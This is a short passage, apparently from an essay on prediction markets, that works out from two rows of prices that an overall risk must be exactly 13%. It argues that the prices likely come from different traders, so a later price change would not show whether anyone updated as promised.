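The overall risk has to lie between the two numbers in each row. The first row puts it at 13% or lower and the second at 13% or higher, so it must be exactly 13%. A trader who believed all of these numbers would have to be certain that revenue will keep doubling and that no such shutdown will happen, and probably nobody is certain of both. The prices more likely came from different people, or from the same person on different days, so if one of these indicators resolves, a change in the price won't show whether anyone updated as they had said they would.
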